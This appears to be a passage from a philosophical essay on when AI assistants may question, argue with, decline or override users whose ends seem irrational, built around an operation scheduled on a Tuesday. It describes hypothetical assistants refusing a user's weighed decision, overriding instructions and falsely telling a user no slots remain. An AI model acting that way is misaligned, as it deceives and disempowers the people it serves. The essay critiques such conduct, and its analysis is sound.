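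Assistants may also get better at telling the cases apart. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI can help people overcome their biases while preserving their freedom to choose. He notes that Mill and Hayek defended that freedom partly by appeal to what people know. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* warns that if people should choose for themselves because they know best, the case for leaving them alone weakens once an AI knows better.

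The examples in *Brave New Nudge* are a person's gaps in information, her biases and what she will want next year. An assistant that knew all of this would be very good at applying her own standards. But it could know exactly how she will feel on Tuesday and still have no special insight into whether she has a reason to care about that now.

The orthogonality thesis suggests that even a very intelligent assistant might lack that insight, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that being very good at means-end reasoning therefore does not guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and leaves open whether some of their ends are irrational. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a fully rational agent would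 see that the day of the week doesn't matter to how bad a pain is, and that a superintelligence would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. A commenter replied that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays could be crazy and yet compatible with perfect intelligence, because reasoning leads people towards coherent views and many false views are coherent. A value-based theorist can therefore accept the thesis. Whatever one thinks about rational ends, the thesis may not describe the systems people actually build. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that it applies to language models, since they absorb human values from the text they learn from. If so, they may also have absorbed some of our mistakes about ends.

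The number of people who use assistants is another reason for caution. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. An assistant with narrow ideas about how to live could press them on millions of people at once. Fewer people might then live in the unusual ways that could show those ideas to be wrong.

Some reasons for leaving a choice to the person have nothing to do with accuracy. A value-based theorist may think that running one's own life is worth a good deal, even when one does it badly. Mill thought that a man's way of living was best "because it is his own mode". On that view, choosing the Wednesday operation for a man might spare him pain and still leave him worse off overall, though most of us could be sure of this only if the operation were very mild.

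### From informing to overriding

The false-alarm argument and the appeal to running one's own life apply mainly to overriding people. An assistant can also take much milder steps, such as informing the principal, asking a question, arguing, or declining to help.

Informing the person is the easiest response to defend. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification for model behavior, under which the model should make clear any risks a person may not have considered and then respect the person's choice. The assistant can tell the man who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more. He already knows this, so the reminder takes a few seconds of his time and changes nothing.

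Asking is more useful, because the assistant often can't apply the own-standards rule until it knows what the standards are. If it asks "Is there a reason for the Tuesday?", it might learn about the sister with the car, or discover a false belief about which surgeon is on duty. Christiano thought that an aligned AI should decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. For an operation, one question is probably not too annoying. In the invented example, the assistant would ask 990 people who didn't need the question, but that inconvenience is small compared with the benefit of reaching the other 90.

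The own-standards rule begins to restrict the assistant when it argues with the man. The rule lets it point out that his choice conflicts with something else he wants, but if it tells him that agony is worth avoiding on any day, whatever he cares about, it relies on a standard he may not share. A strict reading of the rule would forbid this, which seems excessive, because friends often argue about what is worth wanting, and someone who hears an argument can reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as involving interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, and a plain argument doesn't obviously interfere with either.

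An assistant can, however, argue too hard. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, deducts 8 points if an assistant makes an important decision for the user or strongly pushes for one option. It deducts 4 for subtler steering, such as biased framing. One might expect a larger deduction for hidden influence, since the user has less chance to resist it.

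If the assistant declines to make the booking, the man can still telephone the hospital. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which compares assistants to professionals with a duty to serve their clients' interests, discusses a request for tips on the best vape. It suggests that an assistant could refuse to take part in egregious acts, such as illegal ones, but still give people information that might harm them. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an assistant that manages recordings of a person's brain activity and refuses to share them with a company it distrusts, although its user has weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. Warning her or suggesting a safer arrangement would leave the decision with her. The more people depend on assistants, the more declining to help resembles overriding their decisions. If the hospital accepts bookings only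 through assistants, a refusal may prevent the man from having the operation.

An assistant can also refuse a request because it would harm other people. If Caligula asked it to book an operation for a prisoner who didn't need one, it could refuse without taking a view on whether Caligula's ends were rational. The own-standards rule limits what the assistant may correct in its principal, but doesn't require it to help the principal hurt anyone.

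Overriding the man would mean booking the Wednesday against his instructions, or telling him falsely that the hospital had no Tuesdays left. The lie might feel gentler, but it would give him even less chance to object. Wrongly judging an end irrational matters most here, because the assistant would be changing the treatment of people whose preferences were unusual but sensible. Someone who thinks ends can be irrational could reasonably let an assistant argue with its principal about them and still forbid it to override him.

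People can also agree in advance to more than this. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish imposing goals on users from guidance they have consented to, in which a user authorises an AI to help align her immediate actions with her longer-term aims. If the near-biased woman dislikes her habit of postponing things, she could tell the assistant in January to book the earliest date and to ignore her when she tries to move it.

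The man who starts to mind Tuesday's pain only when Tuesday comes would never give such an instruction for his own protection. On other days he doesn't care about Tuesdays. On a Tuesday he cares very much about the pain he is in, but he is still indifferent to next Tuesday.
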